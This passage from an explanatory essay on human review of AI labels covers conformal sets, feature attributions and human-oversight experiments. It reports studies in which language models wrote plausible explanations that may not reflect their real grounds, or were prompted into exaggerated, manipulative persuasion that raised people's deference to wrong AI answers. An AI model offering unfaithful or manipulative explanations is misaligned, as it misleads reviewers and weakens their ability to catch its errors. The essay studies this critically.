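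A fixed list has the drawback of being the same length for every case. If the system labels a post "threat" with a score of 99%, a list of three adds two labels that are almost certainly wrong. For a very unclear post, three may be too few.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction adjusts the length to the case. It produces a set of labels that is meant to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The standard recipe has three steps:

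1. Take cases that the model did not train on and whose right labels are known. For each one, calculate 1 minus the score that the model gave to the right label. A high result means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and find the cut-off. With n cases and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the result at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new case, keep every label for which 1 minus its score is no higher than the cut-off.

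With 99 held-out posts and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th result. If that is 0.75, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.25. For "You're finished, I'm coming for you", the reviewer sees threat (0.55) and harassment (0.30), but not quotation (0.10) or other (0.05). A post with a score of 0.90 for threat would get only that label.

The method works because the new post comes from the same source as the old ones. Its result is therefore equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 when placed among the 99 old results. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. That chance holds even when the model's scores are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer sets.

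The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the held-out ones, and a new slang term or a coordinated campaign can break that condition.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it does not give the probability that the set for a particular post contains the right label. In our example, the model's own scores give the two labels a combined probability of 85%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, a 2026 paper, gives an example from medical images in which one method's sets contained the right label 91% of the time overall, but only about 75% of the time for the images on which the model was least reliable.

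*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, another 2026 study, tested models that distinguished Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism and healthy controls. The single-label version was right 89% of the time overall but identified only 53 of 513 patients with atypical parkinsonism. The conformal sets included that diagnosis for 503 of them. But the average set contained 1.85 of the three possible labels, so a doctor would often still have had to choose between them. No doctors took part, so the study did not measure how well they would have chosen.

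A set of labels also gives the reviewer no basis for choosing among them. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, a 2025 analysis, finds that the best way for a person to use a set is not well defined. Threat and harassment could appear together with scores of 0.55 and 0.30, or of 0.45 and 0.44, and the reviewer should need more contrary evidence to choose harassment in the first case. The screen can avoid this problem by showing the scores next to the labels.

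Showing a set of possible labels is of little use when there are only two labels. A set containing both "threat" and "not a threat" shows only that the classification is uncertain, and a confidence score already shows that in more detail.

### Trials of prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested conformal sets in a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Some named an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, some chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, and some decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, participants got either no help, a list of the model's three most probable labels, or a conformal set. The lists and sets contained the right label about equally often, and neither came with scores.

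People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with three-label lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with the lists. They were not consistently faster. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with slightly longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the longer version produced fewer one-label sets, the cases where people did best.

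This suggests that much of the benefit came from cases in which the set contained only the model's top label. The trial had no group that saw only the top label with its score, so it cannot show that sets are better than this simpler display. In the emotion task, the model's top label was also right 67.2% of the time, well above the accuracy of the people using its sets.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label images, with 1,000 labels to choose from. Participants saw no predictions, the top label with its score, the top ten labels with scores, or a conformal set without scores. Three quarters of the images had severe distortions, such as blur or frost, that the model had not been prepared for. Images counted as "hard" if the model gave the right label a low score.

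| Images | Average size of set | Accuracy with top label | Accuracy with ten labels | Accuracy with conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Label sets helped most when the model's first choice was often wrong and the set was still fairly short. On hard undistorted images with sets of about 8 labels, people who saw the sets did best, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. On similar images with sets of about 50 labels, they were only 52.8% accurate.

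The sets did harm on easy distorted images. The model's top label was right for every one of these images, but people who saw a set chose a wrong label about one time in five. The lack of scores may have contributed, since the other two displays showed the model's confidence in its top label.

In the last row of the table, sets beat the other displays only because those displays made people less accurate. People who saw no predictions scored 52.2% on those images, and the 91-label sets did not improve on that. The sets contained the right answer for 90% of these images, compared with only 20% for the ten-label list. But the distortions had voided the coverage guarantee, so coverage might not stay this high with other kinds of unfamiliar input.

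Longer displays also led more people to choose only from the labels shown. On undistorted images, 39% of participants who saw only the top label took all their answers from the display, compared with 95% of those who saw ten labels and 90% of those who saw sets. Participants also took slightly longer with ten labels or a set. *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation* (2026) similarly reports that users choosing among AI-written passages for peer reviews found several candidates helpful but mentally tiring.

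Some designers go further and let people choose only from the set. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) summarises earlier work in which people answered more accurately under this restriction than when they could choose any label. The restriction is risky when reviewers have evidence the AI lacks. With 90% coverage, the right label can be missing in as many as one case in ten, and a reviewer who knew it would have no way to enter it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes a less restrictive design in which the person first lists the plausible labels and an algorithm then combines that list with the AI's.

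For a system with several labels, the trials support showing alternatives only when there are a few serious ones. It also seems sensible to show their scores and let the reviewer choose a label other than those shown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the list of predicted labels is very long, it may be better to hide it and let the reviewer label the case unaided.

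## Showing top features and written explanations

A reviewer who sees only a confidence score of 80% for "threat" can't tell what in the post led the model to that label. Many screens add an explanation, usually a list of the inputs that mattered most or a few sentences of text. In most experiments, explanations haven't helped people catch more errors, even though they can reveal that the model relied on something irrelevant. Some have made people accept more wrong labels.

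### Adding up a score

Feature attribution is easiest to follow for a model that simply adds. Such a model starts from a base value, and each feature of the post raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount. The total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the post is a threat, so 0 means 50% and a positive total means that a threat is more likely than not. Here is an invented example:

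| Feature | Push in log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −2.0 | start at 0.14 |
| The word "kill" | +2.1 | × 8.2 |
| A named target | +1.0 | × 2.7 |
| Earlier violations by the account | +0.7 | × 2.0 |
| A joking emoji | −0.4 | × 0.67 |
| Total | 1.4 | 4.1 |

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)) = 0.80

The base value corresponds to a probability of 12% for a post with none of these features. Some screens convert the pushes into percentage points, which are more familiar but depend on the order in which the features are added. Adding "kill" first raises the probability by 40 points, from 12% to 52%, while adding it last raises the probability by 47 points, from 33% to 80%.

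### What a reviewer can check with the list

Suppose the list of top features leads the reviewer to the word "kill", and she sees that it is part of a quoted song lyric. She would have noticed this anyway in a short post, but in a ten-page document the list could save her a long search.

If she then subtracts the 2.1, she gets a total of −0.7 and a probability of 33%, which is the score the model would give to the same post without the word. The probability that this post is a threat depends instead on how often people who quote the lyric at a named person mean it, which the list doesn't show.

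The list can also reveal a problem with the basis for a label. Without the account's past violations, the score would be 67%, below the 70% threshold used in earlier examples. If the platform's rules define a threat by what the post says, the reviewer has reason to look harder at a label that depends on the account's history.

It may also help her avoid counting evidence twice, because it shows her that the word "kill" is already in the score.

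A reviewer cannot tell from the list whether the label is right. If 100 posts have exactly these four features, the model gives them all the same score and the same list. If the scores are calibrated, about 80 of those posts are threats and about 20 are not. To tell which are which, the reviewer has to use something outside the list, such as the wording around "kill".

The list of top features also doesn't show which inputs the model never received. If the rest of the thread is missing from a list of the top three features, the model may have read the thread and given it little weight, or it may never have received it. The difference matters because the thread is private evidence only if the model never received it. A permanent note on the screen listing the model's inputs would tell reviewers which is the case.

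### Attribution for models that don't add

In most modern classifiers, the effect of one word on the score depends on the other words, so the screen can't show a fixed effect for each word. Attribution methods estimate a word's effect by changing the input and observing how the score changes.

The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The averages add up to the difference between the base value and the final score, as in the additive model. With 20 features there are over a million combinations to score, so the software usually samples them or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

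Suppose a post contains both "kill" and "murder", and either word alone is enough to raise the model's log-odds from −2.0 to 1.5. Whichever word SHAP adds first gets credit for the 3.5 increase, and the other gets none. SHAP averages the credit over the two orders, so each word gets 1.75.

A simpler method removes one feature at a time from the complete post. Removing "kill" leaves the score at 1.5 because "murder" is still there, so "kill" gets zero. "Murder" gets zero for the same reason. The two words at the top of SHAP's list would therefore not appear on this method's list. Another common method, LIME, scores many altered copies of the post and fits a simple additive model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Depending on that weighting, LIME could give each word anything from about 0 to 1.75.

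All these figures describe the same model correctly, but they measure different things. A reviewer who learns that "kill" was part of a lyric can't assume that removing the word would lower the score by 1.75, since in this example the score would not change.

The methods also need a replacement for a missing feature, and SHAP typically uses values from a set of comparison cases. If these are ordinary posts, "kill" gets a large attribution. If they are posts the system has already flagged, the attribution is smaller because many of them also contain violent words. An organisation that changes its attribution method or comparison set can therefore change every list of top features on the screen, even if all the labels stay the same.

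### Highlighting gender

Reviewers who see a feature they object to on the list may override the AI more often without overriding it any better. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Participants read the biographies and decided whether to override the AI. The explanations highlighted either words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "schools", or words that indicate gender, such as "he" and "she".

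People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override when the highlighted words were about gender, because they suspected bias. But these overrides were no more accurate than the ones people made after seeing job-related words.

The suspicion was reasonable, because a model that relies on "she" might well mislabel female professors as teachers. But the highlighted word is only a reason to distrust the model in general, and doesn't show which labels are wrong. A reviewer who objects to any use of gender would do more good by reporting it to the model's maintainers than by overriding a few labels.

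### Why "threat" and not "harassment"

When there are more than two labels, a reviewer often hesitates between two of them. A contrastive explanation shows what favours one of those labels over the other. In an additive model, it is the difference between the feature attributions for the two labels.

The previous section's example, "You're finished, I'm coming for you", had raw scores of 2.4 for threat and 1.8 for harassment. They might break down like this:

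| Part of the post | Push towards threat | Push towards harassment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| "You're finished" | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| "I'm coming for you" | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

An ordinary attribution for "threat" would list "You're finished" as evidence for that label, but the comparison with "harassment" counts it as evidence against, because it raises the harassment score more. Only "I'm coming for you" favours "threat" over "harassment", so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the writer meant it literally.

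The system also has to choose which label to compare with. It could use the AI's second choice or the label a person would probably have picked. Buçinca and colleagues took the second approach in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), explaining how the AI's reasoning differs from a likely human answer. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations of the AI's choice did, without reducing accuracy.

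That benefits moderators who will judge thousands of similar posts, and it might eventually make them better at spotting the AI's mistakes. But the result doesn't show that contrastive explanations improve overrides, because learning to do a task better is different from catching more wrong labels.

### Does a written explanation give the real grounds?

A language model can label a post and then write a paragraph defending the label. The paragraph is easier to read than a table of log-odds, but it may not describe how the model arrived at the label, even if it fits both the post and the label. Attribution methods, by contrast, calculate their figures from the model's behaviour.

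A model's written explanation can influence its label only if the model writes the explanation first. Even then, the explanation may omit something that affected the label.

Two experiments show how easily written explanations can vary. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label 60 news articles by political leaning twice, once with a one-sentence explanation and once with a three-point explanation. Eight of the articles got a different label the second time, and GPT-4 supplied an explanation for each label. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations of predictions about 116 people. The facts were the same in all three versions, and so was the prediction for 111 of the people, but the extremely persuasive versions included exaggerated and manipulative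 language.

An organisation can test whether an explanation is faithful by editing the input. If the explanation cites a named target, engineers can remove the name and run the model again. If the label and score don't change, the name probably wasn't decisive. They can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as dialect spelling. If that changes the label, the explanation left out something that affected the classification.

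A compromise is to calculate a feature attribution and have a language model put it into sentences. This ties the text to the classifier's behaviour, at least if the language model transcribes the figures correctly, but it may not make the text useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations of this kind on five practical tasks, using text that had been written for a forecasting system and had scored well for quality. It found that text with high quality scores could still be unhelpful, and that reassuring text could hide a failure of the forecasting model. The tests used language models in place of human users, so they are only weak evidence about reviewers.

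### Written explanations and agreement

Marusich and colleagues tested their GPT-4o explanations on 320 people. Each participant saw a table of facts about 20 students or 20 adults and predicted whether each student would pass a course or whether each adult earned more than a set amount. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, and the others also saw one of the three kinds of explanation. The AI's predictions were correct about 67–76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

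Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy did not change significantly. An unplanned analysis suggested that the more persuasive texts may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

People may be more likely to change their answer when the explanation is longer. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people who saw a three-point explanation had about three times the odds of changing their answer compared with people who saw one sentence. If 10% of the one-sentence group had switched, for example, 25% of the other group would have. Some of the labels also differed between the groups, so length may not explain the whole difference. No group saw a label without an explanation.

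In a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, 228 experienced evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Those with AI were 19% more likely to make the AI's recommended decision, especially when it was a rejection. The rationales increased compliance further but did not improve the decisions. Evaluators agreed with the AI more often when its rationales were more persuasive or were consistent across the judging criteria.

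*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that the rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise, so expertise apparently gave little protection.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes what seems to be a newer version of the study. In the 2025 version, AI recommendations improved decisions compared with no AI, with or without rationales. In the newer version, only recommendations without rationales did. Rationales also discouraged people from overriding the AI when it was wrong, and evaluators rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. "Wrong" here means that the AI disagreed with the panel, whose view is a reasonable standard but doesn't establish which proposals would succeed.

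### When the reviewer knows something the AI does not

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave people an important fact that the AI lacked, which none of the experiments above did. The 752 participants played hiring managers. Each applicant had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula decided who was a good hire, giving the most weight to fit (1.5), then experience (1.2) and education (1).

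The AI never received the fit rating. Participants also lacked it for the first 20 applicants, but for the next 20 the researchers gave it to them and told them the AI didn't have it. For each applicant, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

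| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the fit rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once people had the fit rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People did use the fit rating, and it made all three groups much more accurate. But those who saw the AI's reasoning went against its recommendations less often, and their accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points less. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning led people to use their own knowledge less.

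The loss from crowding out is probably smaller than those 2 to 3 points. Seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy for the first 20 applicants, when following the AI was a good idea, and people who start out more accurate gain less from the fit rating even if they use it equally well. The agreement figures are firmer evidence, because people who knew the AI lacked the most important fact still followed it about 4 points more often if they had read its reasoning.

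A reviewer can make this mistake by treating a good explanation as evidence for the label. In the earlier lyric example, the evidence left odds of 1/2 that the label was right, so she should override it. Suppose she also reads an explanation and feels that one this good is three times as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong. Her odds triple to 1.5, a 60% probability, and she accepts the label. If the model writes equally good explanations for right and wrong labels, she should have ignored this one.

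### Explanations that make errors cheap to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews earlier experiments on AI explanations. In many of them, explanations didn't help people tell good advice from bad, or made them worse at it. In others, people did better with explained advice than alone, but they may just have been following an AI that was better than they were. People and AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone in only a few experiments.

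Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that the results are mixed because people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no reason to stop relying on the AI, but an explanation that makes checking much easier should reduce overreliance.

The idea can be written as a simple condition. Let p be the probability that the label is right, d the chance that a check would expose a wrong label, B what correcting an error is worth to the reviewer, and c the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile for her when

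(1 − p) × d × B > c

Suppose the AI's label has an 80% chance of being right (p), a check has a 90% chance of catching an error (d), and the reviewer would give ten minutes of work to correct an error. She should then spend up to 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 minutes on a check, so she will look at a highlighted line that takes ten seconds but won't read a thread that takes five minutes. A good explanation reduces the time a check takes (c) or makes the check more likely to catch an error (d).

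Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a line through the maze to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In an experiment with 340 people, the line made no difference to overreliance in small or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Solving a maze that size takes much more effort than checking a line.

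Another 170 people got the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They relied on wrong suggestions more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people who got no explanation. The researchers then made errors very obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

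In an experiment with 114 people on the largest mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In a final experiment, 76 people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a line than for written directions.

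### How far the account goes

This account fits most of the results above. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, participants already had the table of facts, and an argument about those facts was no easier to check than the facts themselves. In the hiring experiment, the AI's reasoning could help people check how it had used education and experience, but the AI's errors came largely from the missing fit rating, which the reasoning didn't mention. The highlighted gender words were easy to see but didn't show whether the person was a teacher or a professor.

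This account doesn't explain every result. It predicts that people will rely on the AI just as much as before if an explanation doesn't help them check its answer, and this happened with the written directions in the mazes. But in the other experiments that compared written explanations with the AI's answer alone, people relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation. Persuasion probably has an effect of its own, because a language model's paragraph reads like an argument and is more persuasive than a list of turns.

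The account is also easy to apply after the fact, because one can always say that a failed explanation was too hard to check or that the task was too easy. A stricter test would be to measure how long checking takes with and without each explanation, and then predict which explanations will help.

People may also avoid explanations that would be easy to read. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) reports an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers reviewing real applications for $10,000. They often chose not to see why the AI rated one applicant riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They skipped it more often when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that bonuses made people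 more careful, but those bonuses rewarded correct answers, which the explanation helped people find. A loan officer who only wants the loan repaid may see nothing to gain from learning that the AI's advice is unfair.

Most importantly, the line through a maze is a complete argument for the AI's answer, and a single break in the line proves that the argument fails. Few explanations of a "threat" label are that complete or that easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlighted words give incomplete information about a model, and that methods such as SHAP don't necessarily show whether the model's prediction is true. They add that some tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, have no single correct answer.

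As in the mazes, a moderation screen can point the reviewer to something she can check quickly. For the post about the leftovers, a language model might write that the author expresses a clear intention to kill a specific person. That sounds serious but gives her nothing to check. A more useful explanation would highlight "kill" in the post and add a line such as "Not available to the model: the rest of the thread", so that she knows where to look for evidence against the label.

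None of these experiments tested that format, so an organisation should try it on cases with known labels before adopting it. Some reviewers should see only the label and score, because without that comparison the organisation can't tell whether the explanation helped. The trial should separately count the wrong labels reviewers catch and the right labels they overturn.

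## Showing source evidence, and choosing when to reveal the AI's label

The reviewer in the earlier example would not spend five minutes reading the thread around a post. If the screen already shows the ten messages before the post, the same check takes about 20 seconds, and she will probably do it.

Source evidence can therefore make a label easier to check, even without an explanation. How much it helps seems to depend on what else is on the screen, and perhaps on whether the reviewer has already seen the AI's label.

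### What a reviewer needs to check a label

Much of a reviewer's private evidence is in the full item and its context, so these are the most important things to show. The screen can also point out the passage that triggered the label, but a reviewer who reads only that passage has much the same evidence as the model. Highlighting the passage within the full text is safer than showing it as a separate excerpt.

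The reviewer also needs to see the rule behind the label. Suppose the platform counts a post as a threat only if a reasonable reader would fear violence. A reviewer who thinks any violent wording counts will accept labels she should override, even if she reads the whole post.

A case's history can change the meaning of a harmless-looking post. "See you tonight" may be a threat if the recipient has blocked the sender three times. But if the AI's label already reflects the sender's record, a reviewer who sees both may count the record twice. And if the screen shows that a colleague upheld the label last week, the reviewer may simply agree with the colleague.

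Last comes the note suggested in the previous section, which states what the model did not have.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, describes an "evidence packet" for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If a statement prints a payroll payment as "(480,000.00)", with brackets marking a negative amount, the packet contains an image of that part of the page, the text exactly as printed, the amount the software derived from it, the column it comes from and the running balance. It also includes the confidence score and the result of an arithmetic check. If the software recorded the payment as money received, the reviewer can see whether it misread the characters, ignored the brackets or chose the wrong column.

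Lonkar also wants separate markings for information that is missing, illegible or ambiguous. If the tax number field is just blank, the reviewer can't tell whether the invoice has no number or the software failed to read it. The proposal is sensible but purely theoretical.

Evidence also helps only if reviewers have time to read it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, they wanted a clearer idea of their own task and of what the AI was good and bad at. The researchers didn't measure whether providing what participants wanted would help them catch more errors.

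### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a large Google DeepMind experiment that separated source evidence from the AI's opinion of it. People checked the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence beforehand, and their majority verdict counted as the correct label.

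The AI checker was a fine-tuned language model. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate". Its confidence score was the share of repeated runs that reached the same verdict.

The AI classified 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for crowd workers without help. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the workers who rated each sentence. Using the workers' votes for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure this gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

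Next, they tested what to show the workers on these difficult sentences. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each:

- no help from the AI;
- the AI's search results;
- the search results with the quotations the AI had selected;
- six displays with different combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence;
- a "debate" with two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not.

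The table gives the accuracy of individual workers on the 280 sentences for three of these conditions.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two numbers in its row. One figure caption in the paper gives the overall accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the detailed results give 67.3%, which is also consistent with the two accuracies beside it.

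The quotations helped workers when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's sources can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong. If the AI misreads a web page, for instance, a worker can still interpret the quotation correctly.

Adding the reasoning and verdicts made workers agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right. The catch rate fell from about 62% without help to about 45%. Adding the confidence score didn't solve this, although the AI's confidence was no higher than 62% on any of these sentences. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw a verdict and its score but no reasoning also did worse than unaided workers.

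Neither search results alone nor the debate made a clear difference. Workers may have ignored them, and the debate had twice as much text as the next longest display.

If the rates in the table held for other queues, reviewers would be more accurate with the display that includes verdicts than with quotations alone once the AI was right in more than about 74% of cases, but they would still miss more of its errors. The researchers found that some fuller displays worked better on higher-confidence sentences, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than people using any of the displays.

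### How firm the result is

The evidence for overreliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The drop in workers' accuracy where the AI was wrong was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), and it recurred when the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy. The overall gain in accuracy from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, which is modest evidence when nine displays are compared with the same unaided group. Among workers who could earn the bonus, those with quotations were right 72.4% of the time and those without help 68.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

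Quotations also took time. Every display made workers slower than having no help, and search results alone slowed them most.

In a later wave, workers from the same pool had improved with practice, and those without help judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly. Quotations no longer raised accuracy, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

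This also casts doubt on the study's highest overall accuracy, 91.3% across all 1,918 sentences, up from 89.3%, when workers with quotations handled the low-confidence ones. The 89.3% came from the first wave, while many of the workers behind the 91.3% may have had more practice. In the later wave, the same procedure gave 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice.

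These results come from crowd workers doing one task. The AI was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old, and people would outperform a better checker on fewer sentences. Quotations are also unusually useful in fact-checking, because a web page can settle whether a sentence is true. A moderator deciding whether a flatmate is joking has no quotation that settles the question, although the rest of the thread may come close. For moderation, the study supports showing the thread without the AI's argument, at least on doubtful cases, but we can't tell from it how much this would help.

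### Call workers who could look past the score

Some evidence from real work suggests that access to the original records protects people from a faulty system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model trained on past cases calculated from government records. The screen marked an investigation as "mandatory" if the estimated risk that a child would later be removed from home was high enough. A worker could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

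A software fault then fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so some scores on the screen were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly marked.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with an understated score and about 30% of the others. These choices look sound, because more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

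The workers had heard the call and could look up the government records, which still held the correct information. They had also done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped. The score came without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers not to look at the records. The researchers studied past decisions, so they couldn't test any of these factors separately.

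The workers still went along with more than half of the wrong "mandatory" marks. The study also can't show how many of those families they would have investigated without the mark. "Wrong" here means the score differed from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, not that it misjudged the danger to a child.

A fault like this is probably easier to catch than an ordinary classifier error. A worker who opens the record can see that the score leaves out a family's long history, but an error is less obvious from the record when the model has the right inputs and draws the wrong conclusion from them. The study still gives a good reason not to replace the original material with a summary, since a summary made from the same bad inputs would have hidden the fault.

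### Telling people what the model lacks

Reviewers often don't know which information the model used. Child-welfare call screeners have told interviewers that they were unsure about this and wanted the screen to help (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022, *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*). The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues can't show whether telling reviewers what the AI lacks helps, because everyone who received the missing fact was also told that the AI lacked it.

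Holstein and colleagues tested the effect of telling people which facts a model lacks. They asked 664 people to predict the sale prices of 24 houses with the help of a simple statistical model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, three of which the model did not have: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. One group was not told that the model lacked these facts. A second group got a message at the start that listed the missing facts and suggested taking this into account. A third group saw the message with every house, with the three facts highlighted in yellow.

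Everyone learned the true prices of the first 12 houses after predicting them, but not those of the last 12, which were the test. On average, people's predictions in all three groups were closer to the true prices than the model's, by about $17,500 without a message, $15,600 with the single message and $20,200 with the repeated one. Neither message improved accuracy significantly.

The repeated message did change how people reached their predictions. People with a lot of experience browsing houses often ignored the model when they didn't see the message, but tended to start from the model's price and adjust for the missing facts when they did. Less experienced people gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish.

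The single message made less experienced people less accurate. They may have remembered that the model was missing something but not what it was, and adjusted its prices badly. A general warning in training that "the AI does not see everything" could have the same effect. A note that appears with the case and names the missing item seems safer.

The note should also be short. During practice, both messages seem to have led less experienced people to use the type of heating, which added almost nothing to the information the model already had. For the leftovers post, the note should mention "the rest of the thread" but probably not the poster's time zone.

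The experiment may understate how much a good note can help. People had only eight facts to read, and feedback on the first 12 houses helped them discover for themselves that bathrooms and finish mattered. Reviewers with dozens of fields and no feedback would need a reminder more. But that is a guess, and predicting a price is different from accepting or overriding a label.

### Label first, own judgment first, or label on request

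Most screens show the AI's label as soon as the case opens. This is quick, but the label can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. A reviewer who sees the label "threat" before reading the post may look for signs of a threat and stop when she finds one.

The screen can instead have her choose a label before it shows the AI's, and then let her change her answer. Or it can show the AI's label only if she clicks a button. Designers call this cognitive forcing, which means changing a task to interrupt quick, habitual judgments and make people think. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Requiring a reason is another way to slow reviewers down.

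An early test with AI advice came from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. Some had no help. Others immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs:

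- they made their own choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer;
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button;
- they waited 30 seconds for it while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image.

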